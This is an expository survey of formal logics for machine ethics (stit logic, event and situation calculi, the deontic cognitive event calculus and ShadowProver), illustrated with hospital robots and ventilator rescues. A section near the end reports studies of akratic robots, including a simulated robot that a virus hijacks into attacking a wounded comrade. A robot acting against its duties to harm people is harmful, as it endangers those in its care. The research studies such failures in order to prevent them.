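So a robot that can save the patient either saves her or refrains from saving her. A code can forbid refraining with the same operator it uses to forbid stabbing. The formula ⊙[α cstit: ¬R] fairly renders the second half of the First Law. It requires a rescue from a robot that can guarantee one, and nothing from a robot on another continent. The sketch by Bringsjord and colleagues would have obliged both robots to act. The formula's weakness is that it covers only guaranteed rescues. A robot with a 99% chance of saving someone counts as unable to save her, and so can't be guilty of refraining.

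A weaker formula, ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: the patient dies]], only forbids the robot to see to it that the patient dies. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered the same pattern when writing traffic rules in this logic, and noted that such a duty stays in force, trivially met, when the harm is unavoidable. A plain duty to prevent the harm lapses in that case. On the ward, though, under the weaker formula the robot may wait, because the nurse might come, so waiting doesn't guarantee that the patient dies.

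If the nurse is off duty, only histories h2 and h4 remain. Waiting then guarantees that the patient dies, so a robot that waits sees to it that she dies, just as it would by pulling the tube out. The two halves of the First Law therefore coincide when the robot is the only possible rescuer, though they differ when somebody else might step in. Stit describes an action only by the histories it leaves open, so anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die even when there is no other rescuer has to add a separate statement about how the death comes about.

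### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues used Horty's logic in the worked example of their 2006 paper. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and should gradually come off it as she recovers. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very expensive drug controls. R1 could end H1's life support without authorisation, to get organs for five people who will soon die without them. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

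There are four candidate ethical codes:

- J: R1 ought to see to it that H1's life support ends.
- J*: J holds, and R2 ought to see to it that the drug is late.
- O: R2 ought to see to it that the drug is not late.
- O*: O holds, and R1 ought to see to it that H1's life support continues.

Bringsjord and colleagues rank the four outcomes with marks from best (+!!) to worst (−!!):

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
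|---|---|---|
| **R1 continues life support** | +!! | − |
| **R1 ends life support** | −! | −!! |

Four queries then test whether the best outcome is provable from each code. The calculation also needs the premise that the robots do what their code requires.

- From J: no. R1 ends H1's life support, so the outcome is −! or −!!, depending on R2.
- From J*: no. Both robots do the worse thing, and the outcome is −!!.
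- From O: no. R2 gives the drug, but the code doesn't mention R1, so both +!! and −! remain possible.
- From O*: yes. R1 continues life support, R2 gives the drug, and the table gives +!!.

Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that under O* "neither robot can perform a misdeed". Their proof doesn't show this, because it relies on the extra premise that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations: if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it sees to it that P. In Horty's semantics, what an agent ought to do at a moment doesn't vary from one history to another, so the double ought is true exactly when the single one is. The premise therefore covers the robots' codes, which contain only single oughts, and amounts to assuming that the robots do everything they ought to do.

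They also compare this premise to a well-known theorem of ordinary modal logic. The premise can't be a theorem of Horty's logic, because there an agent can take an action that isn't optimal. For example, the robot on the ward ought to refit the tube but can wait instead.

The example is useful for comparing codes because it shows that O*, *if obeyed*, leads to the best outcome, and that the other three codes don't guarantee it. The query about O also reveals a missing rule, since a hospital that adopted O would have told R1 nothing about life support. Anyone can spot that gap when there are only two actions, but a prover might find a similar one among thousands of rules. No query to the code can show whether the robots installed in the hospital obey O*.

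### The 2014 rerun

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, ran the example again with a different theorem prover, Hyper. They dropped the stit operators and used standard deontic logic, treating "R1 ends life support" as a simple statement. To justify this, they cited a claim that the two logics are not essentially different. They translated the formulas into a description logic, a logic for classifying things and their relations, and then into Hyper's input format.

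To test O*, they added the statement that the best outcome fails in at least one ideal world, and used Hyper to search for a contradiction. Hyper found one for O* but not for the other codes, which matches the 2006 answers. The proof took 0.048 seconds, or about 2.6 seconds including the translation. Pellet, an existing reasoner for description logics, took about 2.5 seconds.

The rerun doesn't need the premise about obedient robots, because ideal worlds are by definition the ones where everybody complies. For the same reason, it proves only that under O* the best outcome *ought* to come about. Furbach and colleagues describe the query as testing whether that outcome "will come to pass", which is a stronger claim. Leaving out the agents does no harm here, because each action belongs to one robot, but it would on the ward, where either the robot or the nurse could save the patient and we need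 to know whose duty it is.

Provers no longer need that simplification. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives a proof-search algorithm that decides multi-agent stit logics with obligations and checks for loops so that the search always ends.

### Can a ranking of outcomes express a strict prohibition?

Horty derives duties from the values of histories, and some moral theories reject that starting point. Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues write in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics* that deontology treats actions as good or bad in themselves, while utilitarianism cares most about results. Suppose the value of a history is the number of survivors among H1 and the five people waiting for organs. One person survives if R1 continues life support and five survive if R1 ends it, so ending it dominates and the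 logic yields code J. A strict deontologist would say that R1 should not decide by counting survivors.

The usual reply is that the values don't have to measure welfare. If every history where R1 continues life support has the value 1 and every other history has the value 0, R1 is now obliged under the same definitions to continue it, however many people need organs. Any code that sorts histories into permitted and forbidden ones can supply values this way. Bringsjord and colleagues used marks instead of numbers to stay neutral between ethical theories. Baniasadi and colleagues, who try to combine the two theories in stit logic, base even their deontological operator on preferences between worlds.

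The reply works for the intensive-care example but not for every code, because all the agents in Horty's models share one ranking. Consider the rule that a robot must not kill one person even to stop another robot from killing two. Robot A has this duty only if "A kills one" ranks below "B kills two", and robot B has it only if "B kills one" ranks below "A kills two". Two killings by the same robot are presumably worse than one. If the ranking depends only on who kills how many, "A kills one" is then worse than "B kills two", which is worse than "B kills one", which is worse than "A kills two", which is worse than "A kills one", but a ranking cannot be circular. Giving each robot its own ranking removes the circle but leaves no shared ranking from which to derive the pair's duty to rescue both Ann and Ben.

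## Events, deadlines and rescues in the event calculus

Stit logic starts from histories in which the patient lives or dies, so someone must first work out which actions lead to which outcomes. It also doesn't measure time, so it can't show how long the robot can wait. The event calculus helps with both problems by deriving outcomes from dated events.

In logic, a statement of what an action changes doesn't determine what stays the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out this difficulty, known as the frame problem, in the late 1960s. For example, a statement that wheeling a bed down a corridor changes the patient's location doesn't imply that she is still alive at the other end, and nobody could list everything that every action leaves unchanged.

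### The rule of persistence

The event calculus handles this with one general rule about persistence. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as "the patient is alive". Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, uses these predicates, among others:

- Happens(e, t): event e occurs at time t.
- Initiates(e, f, t): if e occurs at t, fluent f starts to hold.
- Terminates(e, f, t): if e occurs at t, f stops holding.
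- HoldsAt(f, t): f is true at t.
- Clipped(t₁, f, t₂): some event between t₁ and t₂ terminates f.

The central rule, with the arrow read as "if", is:

HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(e, t₁) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂)

A fluent holds if an earlier event started it and nothing has ended it since. A similar rule covers fluents that hold from the beginning. The fuller version of the calculus also has mirror-image rules for proving that a fluent does not hold.

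To use the rule, a reasoner has to show that nothing ended the fluent. Shanahan's example is a shooting in which someone loads a gun, sneezes and fires. The effects of loading and firing don't by themselves imply that the victim dies, because the sneeze might have unloaded the gun. The calculus therefore assumes by default that its lists of events and effects are complete. This usually amounts to replacing "if" with "if and only if" in both lists.

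### The last moment to save the patient

Suppose time runs in whole numbers and an event at time t changes facts at t + 1. A patient depends on a ventilator, which disconnects at time 3. She dies if it has been disconnected at three successive times. Writing *Off* for "the ventilator is disconnected", the theory is:

- Initiates(Disconnect, Off, t)
- Terminates(Reconnect, Off, t)
- Terminates(Die, Alive, t)
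- Happens(Die, t) ← HoldsAt(Alive, t) ∧ HoldsAt(Off, t − 2) ∧ HoldsAt(Off, t − 1) ∧ HoldsAt(Off, t)
- At the start, Alive holds and Off doesn't.
- Happens(Disconnect, 3)

If nobody acts, the death follows in a few steps:

1. Disconnect happens at 3 and initiates Off, so Off holds at 4.
2. The list contains no Reconnect, so Off still holds at 5 and 6.
3. Only Die terminates Alive, and Die needs three successive times with Off. The first such run is 4, 5 and 6, so Alive holds up to and including 6.
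4. The conditions for Die are therefore true at 6, and Die happens at 6.
5. Die terminates Alive, so the patient isn't alive at 7.

Adding a reconnection to the list changes the result only if it comes early enough:

| Time | Nobody reconnects | Reconnect at 5 | Reconnect at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | off | off | off |
| **5** | off | off, robot reconnects | off |
| **6** | off, patient dies | on | off, robot reconnects, patient dies |
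| **7** | dead | alive | dead |

Reconnecting the ventilator at 6 fails because it takes effect only at 7, so the ventilator still counts as disconnected at 6. The latest time that works is 5, and the earliest is 4, since before that there is nothing to reconnect. Programs can also do this search. Shanahan describes planning as running the calculus backwards, from the wanted outcome to a list of events that would produce it. *Event calculus answer set programming* (Mueller, 2014) explains how to run a discrete-time version on answer set solvers, the kind of software that Gupta and colleagues used for duties.

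So far the theory contains no "ought", so somebody has to add that the patient ought to survive. Since the disconnection has already happened, every future in which she survives includes a reconnection at 4 or 5. The general duty to keep her alive thus becomes a duty to reconnect the ventilator by 5.

The deadline for setting off depends on where the rescuer is. A robot that needs one time step to reach the bed has to leave by time 4. A robot two steps away would have to leave at time 3, before the ventilator registers as disconnected, so it can't have a duty to make this rescue. For that robot to be useful, the hospital needs another rule about where robots wait.

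### Duties that start, end and fail

"The robot ought to reconnect the ventilator" is true at some times and false at others, so it can be a fluent too. *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus* (2003) took this approach to software agents that exchange messages and whose actions create, fulfil or cancel commitments. Artikis and Pitt, in *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, use fluents for obligation, permission and institutional power, and illustrate them with a committee vote. After a motion wins by two votes to one, the chair has the power to declare a result, but is permitted only to declare the motion carried and is obliged to do so. In their example, the chair declares it lost, and a sanction against the chair appears in the record. A hospital needs the same distinction between power and permission for a robot whose signature can end life support but which isn't allowed to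 sign.

Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn, in *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, found the ordinary Initiates predicate too crude for duties. It makes a fluent hold from the next instant, but some duties begin at once (taking off your shoes when you enter a mosque) and others begin after a delay. They therefore gave duties their own predicate, DHoldsAt, and a triggering event with an adjustable delay. They also distinguished maintenance duties, which fail at the first lapse (monitoring a patient's blood pressure throughout an operation), from achievement duties, which need only one success and can fail only at their deadline.

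The ward needs both kinds. Let M be the duty to keep the ventilator connected and R the duty to reconnect it by 5. Leaving out some settings, the axioms of Hashmi and colleagues come to this:

- Start: DHoldsAt(R, t + n) ← Happens(trigger(R, n), t)
- Persistence: once in force, R stays in force until something ends it.
- Discharge: R ends if Reconnect happens while R is in force.
- Deadline: R ends when the event deadline(R) happens.
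- Violation of R: Happens(violation(R), t) ← DHoldsAt(R, t) ∧ Happens(deadline(R), t) ∧ ¬Happens(Reconnect, t)
- Violation of M: Happens(violation(M), t) ← DHoldsAt(M, t) ∧ HoldsAt(Off, t)

One more rule links the two duties, so that a violation of M triggers R without delay:

Happens(trigger(R, 0), t) ← Happens(violation(M), t)

This makes the rescue a contrary-to-duty obligation with a deadline. At time 4 the ventilator is off, which violates M and brings R into force. Hashmi and colleagues provide a setting that ends M at its first violation. Without it, M would be violated again at 5 and trigger R a second time. If the robot reconnects at 4, R is no longer in force at the deadline, 5, so it is not violated. If the robot reconnects at 5, the reconnection coincides with the deadline, and R is still not violated. If nobody reconnects, R is violated at 5 and the patient dies at 6.

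When R fails, the patient is still alive but it is too late to save her. A further duty triggered then could cover calling the doctor or telling the family, but not a rescue. For a backup rescue to work, the robot's deadline has to be earlier than the real one. If the robot has to act at 4, its failure can trigger a duty for the nurse with a delay of one step, and the nurse can still reconnect at 5. The fluents would also need to specify who has each duty, which Hashmi and colleagues' fluents don't.

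A robot that misses this artificial deadline should have to keep trying. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) describes "perdurant" obligations, which stay in force after a missed deadline, alongside any penalty for missing it. Hashmi and colleagues also define perdurant obligations, but their deadline axiom ends every achievement duty at its deadline, so a designer would have to add an exception for perdurant ones.

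Leaving out the deadline is worse, because under the definitions in *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), nobody can violate an obligation that has no deadline. A robot with the open-ended duty "rescue the patient" could delay until the patient had died and still not violate the duty.

Hashmi and colleagues designed their system to check whether businesses comply with regulations. A violation can have a "compensation", a list of further duties that make amends for it, and a process that completes them counts as compliant. This is reasonable for a late invoice but needs care in a hospital. If someone lists "file an incident report" as the compensation for missing R, a robot that lets the patient die and files the report counts as compliant. The system also allows for violations that nothing can compensate, and violating a duty to save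 a life should presumably be one of them.

Treating duties as fluents avoids several paradoxes of standard deontic logic. A duty to bandage a wounded man doesn't imply that he ought to be wounded, because the fluent is only a label that events switch on and off. But very little follows from a label, so a duty to "reconnect the ventilator and silence the alarm" doesn't imply a duty to reconnect the ventilator unless somebody writes a rule for that.

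### Duties in the situation calculus

The main alternative is the situation calculus. As artint.info's *Planning with Individuals and Relations* explains, it attaches facts to states, whereas the event calculus attaches them to times. A situation is the sequence of actions performed so far, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. For each fluent, a single formula gives both the changes and the persistence:

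Off(do(a, s)) ↔ a = disconnect ∨ (Off(s) ∧ a ≠ reconnect)

The ventilator is off after an action if that action disconnected it, or if it was off already and the action didn't reconnect it. This suits a robot comparing possible plans, since each plan leads to its own situation. But the basic version has no clock, so it can't express "by 5" directly.

In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (2020), Claßen and Delgrande use the situation calculus to express conditional obligations about actions. They object that stit logic describes actions only by their effects, which makes it awkward to write rules about named actions or how someone performs them. In their notation, an action can have aspects such as "gently", and a rule has the form δ ⇒ γ, which means that if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ.

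The rules produce a ranking of actions. If the rules are "do not murder" and "if you murder, do it gently", every action other than murder obeys both and gets rank 0. No murder can obey both, so the procedure drops the first rule and keeps the second, which it treats as a rule for exceptional cases. Gentle murder obeys the remaining rule and gets rank 1, and any other murder gets rank 2. Claßen and Delgrande can compile such rankings into a number that ordinary planning software tries to keep low.

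Neither the fluents of Hashmi and colleagues nor the other situation-calculus approaches discussed here grade wrongs like this. But the grades are coarse. A plan's rank is the sum of the ranks of its steps, so if the rules covered every victim, two gentle murders would rank the same as one brutal one. Rules about order have a similar problem. Claßen and Delgrande formalise Chisholm's story with a rule that an agent who is going to help should say so immediately beforehand. In the surgeon's case, telling the patient and then operating gets rank 0, and telling him and then not operating gets rank 2. Any plan that begins without telling him gets rank 1 whether or not the surgeon then operates, so the ranks give a planner no reason to prefer operating. The ranking of four situations described earlier did separate those two cases.

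In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) start from duties that agents create by acting. In their example, unlocking a door creates a duty to get it locked again, and locking it creates a duty to notify the manager. Hospital work involves many such duties. For example, a nurse who takes a patient off the ventilator to clear the tube acquires a duty to put the patient back on.

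A trigger in the event calculus could start the same duty, but Kalala and colleagues keep the possible worlds of standard deontic logic, with situations as the worlds, so a duty to do two things implies a duty to do each. Their formula for how actions change which situations are acceptable is meant to guarantee that the right action creates the duty, that the duty persists through unrelated actions, and that fulfilling the duty ends it. They also extend regression, a method that turns a question about duties after a series of actions into a question about the starting situation.

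The rule for ending a duty seems too strong. After the fulfilling action, it keeps only the acceptable situations in which the required fact is false. Read literally, this implies that once the nurse has reconnected the ventilator, it ought to be disconnected. Ending the duty only requires that the fact be false in *some* acceptable situation. Kalala and colleagues leave violations and the duties that follow them to future work. They assign times to actions but don't set deadlines for duties.

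Neither of these systems represents what the agent knows. In *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus* (2021), Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues add a relation that picks out the situations the agent considers possible, and use it to guide moral choices. In one of their cases, a car can't stop in time for a pedestrian and doesn't know that two more people are crossing the side road it could swerve into. It can perform a sensing action before choosing. On the ward, the robot may not know whether an alarm means a disconnected ventilator or a faulty sensor. If looking takes one step, the robot can look at 4 and still reconnect at 5, but looking at 5 leaves it too late to reconnect. The robot needs both a model of its own knowledge and a clock to work out whether it has time to look.

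### Missing events, falling oxygen and omissions

The proof that time 5 is the last chance depends on the event list being complete. By default, the robot assumes that unlisted events did not happen, including accidents that a rescuer needs to know about. If a visitor knocks the tube loose at time 10 and no sensor registers it, the robot can still prove that the patient is alive at time 20. Adding the missing event removes that conclusion, but by then it may be too late to save the patient.

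Shanahan's fuller version of the calculus partly solves this problem with a predicate called Releases, which suspends persistence for a fluent. A designer could specify that a knock against the bed releases Off. After a knock, the robot can't prove whether the ventilator is connected, so it has a reason to check. However, a released fluent can change any number of times. Shanahan's better method adds a hidden fluent that determines the outcome of the knock, so that the ventilator is either on or off afterwards and stays that way. Neither method helps with events that the designer didn't describe.

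"Disconnected at three successive times" is also a crude stand-in for a falling oxygen level. If the robot reconnects the ventilator at 5 and it comes off again at 6, the count restarts and the patient survives until 9, as if one step of air had restored her completely. Shanahan (1989), in *Representing Continuous Change in The Event Calculus*, noted that the original calculus dealt only with discrete change, and extended it to quantities such as the level of water filling a sink. When the water reaches the overflow, it causes the event that stops it rising. A model could treat oxygen in the same way, with the level falling until it becomes fatal and triggers the death. The deadline would then depend on the patient's condition. With continuous time there may be no last moment at which a rescue works, because reconnecting might save her at any time before the fatal moment but not at that moment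 itself, so the duty has to be to act *before* it.

Omissions are harder to represent. The derivation of the patient's death contains two events, Disconnect at 3 and Die at 6, and the robot takes part in neither. Its failure to help appears only as the absence of a Reconnect event, which is equally an omission by the nurse, the visitors and everybody else. The calculus can show that the patient would have lived if the robot had reconnected at 5, or if the nurse had. The robot's omission stands out only if the robot had the duty R, so the event calculus can't identify whose omission mattered until somebody has assigned the duties. The event list also doesn't distinguish a robot that failed to notice from one that wanted the patient dead, which is one reason later systems add operators for belief and intention.

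Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024), try to separate causing harm from failing to remove it by comparing the start and end of each plan. Their No New Harm principle rules out a plan that ends with a harm that wasn't there at the start, unless every available plan ends with it. Remove Harm rules out leaving an existing harm in place, such as by watching a child drown, if some plan would remove it. Harm Avoidance combines the two, and Limarga and colleagues align it with Asimov's First Law.

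The comparison doesn't really capture who caused what. If the robot lets the ventilator patient die, her death is a new harm, so the robot violates No New Harm even though it did nothing. In Limarga and colleagues' example of a burning building, No New Harm requires a robot to evacuate the employees, whom the fire would otherwise injure. That may be the right answer for protecting life, but it follows from when the harm occurs rather than from any account of omission.

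Harm Avoidance also fails when harms compete, because it can rule out every plan. It does so in the burning building if injuries and damage count equally, and it would do so with Ann and Ben, the two swimmers. Saving either one leaves the other to drown, which another plan would have avoided, and doing nothing leaves both to drown. A robot that acted only on permitted plans would have none to act on, so both swimmers would drown.

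## The deontic cognitive event calculus

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) extends the event calculus with operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, wants, intends and ought to do, so its formulas can distinguish a robot that overlooked a disconnected ventilator from one that wanted the patient to die. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu developed it at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. It descends from a calculus that Arkoudas and Bringsjord built in 2008 to model the false-belief task, a test of whether a child understands that other people can be wrong about something. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) notes that the approach also works with other theories of events, such as the situation calculus.

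### Why "knows" can't be an ordinary predicate

It would be simpler to make beliefs into fluents, so that belief(robot, Off) starts and stops like any other fact. Bringsjord's group, the RAIR Lab, in *the deontic cognitive event calculus dcec*, rejects this shortcut, because ordinary first-order logic allows anyone to replace a name with another name for the same thing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show the damage with a murder case:

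1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))). The agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)). The agent doesn't know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe = owner(knife). Moe owns the knife.
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)), from lines 1 and 3, by replacing "owner(knife)" with "Moe". This contradicts line 2.

The first three lines describe an ordinary situation, like that of a detective halfway through a case. The same thing can happen on the ward. Suppose the robot knows that the patient in bed 4 is allergic to penicillin but doesn't know that this patient is Ann. If K were a predicate, it would follow that the robot knows Ann is allergic, so nobody would see a need to tell it.

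In DCEC, K is a modal operator, and the rules don't allow replacing one name with another inside it. But if a robot knows that the patient in bed 4 is allergic and also knows that Ann is that patient, it can still infer that Ann is allergic.

### Reading the formulas

Every term in DCEC has a type, or sort. Events, moments and fluents come from the event calculus, and DCEC adds agents, action types and actions. The term action(robot, reconnect) combines an agent with the action type "reconnect" to name an action by this robot, which is an event and can start or end fluents. The earlier theory of the ventilator treated Reconnect as an event without specifying who performed it.

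Below, *Off₄* stands for "the ventilator is disconnected at time 4" and *Rec₅* for "the robot reconnects it at time 5", which is written in full as Happens(action(robot, reconnect), 5).

| Formula | In English |
|---|---|
| P(robot, 4, Off₄) | At time 4, the robot perceives that the ventilator is disconnected. |
| K(robot, 4, Off₄) | At time 4, the robot knows that it is disconnected. |
| B(nurse, 4, ¬Off₄) | At time 4, the nurse believes that it is not disconnected. |
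| D(robot, 4, HoldsAt(Alive, 7)) | At time 4, the robot wants the patient to be alive at time 7. |
| I(robot, 4, Rec₅) | At time 4, the robot intends to reconnect the ventilator at time 5. |
| S(robot, nurse, 4, Off₄) | At time 4, the robot tells the nurse that it is disconnected. |
| C(4, Off₄) | At time 4, it is common knowledge that it is disconnected: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. |
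| O(robot, 4, Off₄, Rec₅) | At time 4, if the ventilator is disconnected, the robot ought to reconnect it at time 5. |

Negating the last argument of an O formula turns the duty into a prohibition. The operators can also be nested. For example, K(robot, 4, B(nurse, 4, ¬Off₄)) means that at time 4 the robot knows that the nurse thinks all is well. A duty to speak up depends on this kind of fact.

Whether the condition in O has to be true or the agent has to believe it is less settled than the table suggests. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, read the formula as a duty that applies if the condition holds. Vacura (2020), in *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context*, reports that the designers read it as a duty that applies if the agent believes the condition. If a robot ignores an alarm and so never believes there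 is an emergency, it has failed in a duty on the first reading but had no duty on the second.

The published grammar allows only actions in the last place of the obligation operator, so only actions can be obligatory. The main worked example, about a runaway trolley, breaks this rule because the agent's obligation is that two people not die, which is a state of affairs. For protecting life, the example is the better guide, because we want a rescuer to keep the patient alive and often can't say in advance which action will achieve that.

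### From duty to action

Under the calculus's rules of inference, perceiving something implies knowing it, and knowing it implies that it is true and that the agent believes it. If one agent tells another something, the listener comes to believe only that the speaker believes it. This last rule is sensibly cautious, though it still assumes that the speaker is sincere.

One further rule turns duties into intentions. On the ward it works like this:

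1. P(robot, 4, Off₄), from the robot's sensors.
2. K(robot, 4, Off₄), because perceiving implies knowing.
3. B(robot, 4, Off₄), because knowing implies believing.
4. O(robot, 4, Off₄, Rec₅), from the hospital's code.
5. B(robot, 4, O(robot, 4, Off₄, Rec₅)). The robot believes that it has this duty.
6. K(robot, 4, I(robot, 4, Rec₅)), from lines 3, 4 and 5 by the duty rule. The robot knows that it intends to reconnect the ventilator.
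7. I(robot, 4, Rec₅), because what an agent knows is true.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the same inference in the trolley example. The agent knows that it is in the trolley situation, believes that it ought to save the two people, and actually has that obligation, so it intends to save them.

The duty rule requires both line 4 and line 5, so a robot forms no intention from a duty it doesn't know about, or from a false belief that it ought to switch a ventilator off. The safeguard against false beliefs is hard to build because a robot can access its real duties only through its beliefs about them. The smaller calculus of Govindarajulu and colleagues drops line 4, so an agent acquires the goal if it believes it has a duty and believes the condition is met. This is more realistic, but a robot with a corrupted code would pursue the corrupted goals.

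A separate rule derives action from intention. In the version in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), an agent that intends something at one time perceives it at any later time. Applied to line 7, the rule implies that the robot perceives at time 5 that it is reconnecting the ventilator. An agent knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true, so the robot reconnects the ventilator.

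In this calculus, one can prove that a robot that recognises its duty will do it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord briefly acknowledge that their model leaves out agents that fail to carry out their intentions. But if the robot's gripper jams and it doesn't reconnect the ventilator, adding that fact to the premises produces a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Standard deontic logic has the same problem with the surgeon who didn't operate.

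They also write that their two-place O blocks the standard contradictions of deontic logic. This is plausible for O itself, since the published rules allow hardly any inferences from one obligation to another. But contradictions can still arise through intentions. Suppose a robot can't swim to both Ann and Ben at time 5, but recognises a duty to swim to each of them then. The rules imply that it does both, which is a contradiction. And because this version of the intention rule covers any fact, not only the agent's own actions, a robot that intends the patient to be alive tomorrow could prove that she will be, even if nobody touches the ventilator.

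The rules for knowledge and belief are also idealised. Agents know everything that follows from what they know, and the same holds for belief. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend this as a model of deliberate reasoners such as organisations. But beliefs also carry forward in time, with no rule for dropping them. If the robot believes at time 4 that the nurse will reconnect the ventilator at 5, it still believes this after seeing that she didn't. Its beliefs are then contradictory, so it believes everything, including that the condition of every duty it has is met. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) considers the related case of "adjudicator" machines that have to solve an ethical problem using inconsistent reports from other machines.

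### Robots that act against their judgement

The same researchers have studied what philosophers call akrasia, in which agents don't do what they believe they should. Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, ask whether a robot could suffer from it. Their definition, which Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) reproduce in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, has eight conditions. Roughly, an agent believes it ought to do one thing but wants to do another, and knows it can't do both. Its desire overrides its belief, it does the forbidden thing because of that desire, and it later believes it should have done the first.

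They think a badly engineered robot could meet these conditions, and they demonstrate the idea with two real robots tempted to violate the principles of just war. They call the condition about desire overriding belief "humbling" because they despair of capturing in logic the surge of feeling that accompanies it in people. For the robot, they treat overriding as purely mechanical.

This definition conflicts with the rules described above. If the agent really has the duty and recognises the situation, the rules imply that it does its duty, so it can't also do the forbidden action. Reasoning about akratic robots therefore requires a weaker link between duty and action.

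*Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, by Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, weakens the link between intention and action in a simulation. An intention leads to action only if the robot's machinery for acting isn't busy with something else. The robot has an obligation to help injured comrades, and it can either hand a human a medical kit or push him into a lava pit. When it identifies a wounded comrade and forms the intention to help, a virus keeps that machinery busy and makes the robot attack instead.

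In the first run the robot attacks. It also interprets behaviour by a rule that anyone who acts while knowing the likely effects intended the action. The robot therefore concludes that it intended to harm the man as well as to help him, and its reasoning ends in absurdity. In a second version, Bello and colleagues give it rules for recognising which actions come from its own intentions and a means of controlling itself, which stops the hijack. The example is a good argument for separating intention from action, since the original rule would have implied that the wounded man got his medical kit.

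### Meaning without possible worlds

The designers of DCEC reject possible worlds as an explanation of mental states and duties. The RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* describes the alternative, which starts with a logical system made up of a language, rules of inference and a semantics. The method adds operators for mental states to the language, removes the semantics, and supplies rules for the new operators, so that meaning comes entirely from the rules.

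This is a form of proof-theoretic semantics, which explains meaning primarily through proof rather than truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* traces it partly to Gerhard Gentzen's remark that the rules for introducing a logical word define it. On this view, someone who understands that "p and q" follows from p together with q has grasped what "and" means.

In their talk *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019) gave two reasons for preferring proof-theoretic semantics to possible worlds. They argued that possible worlds don't realistically describe how anyone thinks, and that knowledge needs a justification, which is hard to represent with worlds but natural to represent with proofs. The second reason is better, since agents that believe every consequence of their beliefs, as they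 do in the calculus, aren't very realistic either.

The usual objection is that a logic without separate models has nothing to test its rules against. In a possible-worlds logic, one can check that a rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and can use a counter-model to show that a formula doesn't follow. If the rules themselves define what the operators mean, a bad rule just gives its operator a bad meaning. The intention rule is an example of a bad rule that can go undetected as a result.

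The talk gives a partial reply, for a fragment with belief but no time or quantifiers. It represents each agent by a structure made up of a set of formulas and another such structure for each agent that the first has beliefs about. The robot's structure therefore contains one for the nurse. If the formulas in the nurse's structure imply that the ventilator is connected, the robot believes that she believes it is connected. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show that the fragment's rules fit these structures, and leave soundness and completeness theorems for more operators to future work.

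For obligation, they offer a definition that they label a solution "(sort of)":

O(a, φ, ψ) ≡ [B(a, φ) → K(a, I(a, ψ))]

On this definition, an agent has a duty to do ψ if φ when believing φ would mean that it knows it intends ψ. This reduces duties to dispositions. If a robot sees the disconnected ventilator and intends to do nothing, the right-hand side is false, so the robot had no duty to reconnect the ventilator. And if the arrow is the ordinary "if … then", the right-hand side is true whenever the agent doesn't believe φ. A robot that hasn't noticed the disconnection would then have a duty, if the ventilator is disconnected, to do anything at all, including killing the patient.

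### How ShadowProver works

The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, uses existing provers for first-order logic, which are fast and mature. One obvious way to do that is to treat K and the other operators as predicates, which is fast but leads to the contradiction about the knife. The other is to describe the entire proof system inside first-order logic, which is accurate but, according to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, can be "excruciatingly slow".

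ShadowProver instead hides the modal formulas. Given some premises and a goal, it repeats these steps:

1. Replace each modal formula with a plain symbol, the same symbol for the same formula.
2. Ask a first-order prover, called SNARK, for a proof of the goal. If it finds one, stop.
3. Otherwise, go back to the original formulas and add whatever follows by the modal rules, including what each agent can infer from its own beliefs.
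4. If this adds nothing new, report failure. Otherwise, return to step 1.

In the murder case, "the agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" becomes a symbol such as A₁. The symbol doesn't contain the term "owner(knife)", so the first-order prover can't replace that term with "Moe". But suppose the premises are that the robot knows the ventilator is disconnected, and that a disconnected ventilator needs reconnecting. The first round fails because the prover has only an opaque symbol and an unrelated conditional to work with. Step 3 then adds that the ventilator *is* disconnected, because knowledge implies truth, and the second round succeeds.

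The most detailed published timings come from the paper on counterfactuals, which are sentences such as "if the robot had reconnected the ventilator at 5, the patient would have lived". In that paper, "if φ had been true, ψ would have been" follows from a set of premises when some part of the set is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried 16 small problems with between 2 and 15 premises:

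| Task | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| **Prove a correct counterfactual** | 2.5 s | 11.1 s |
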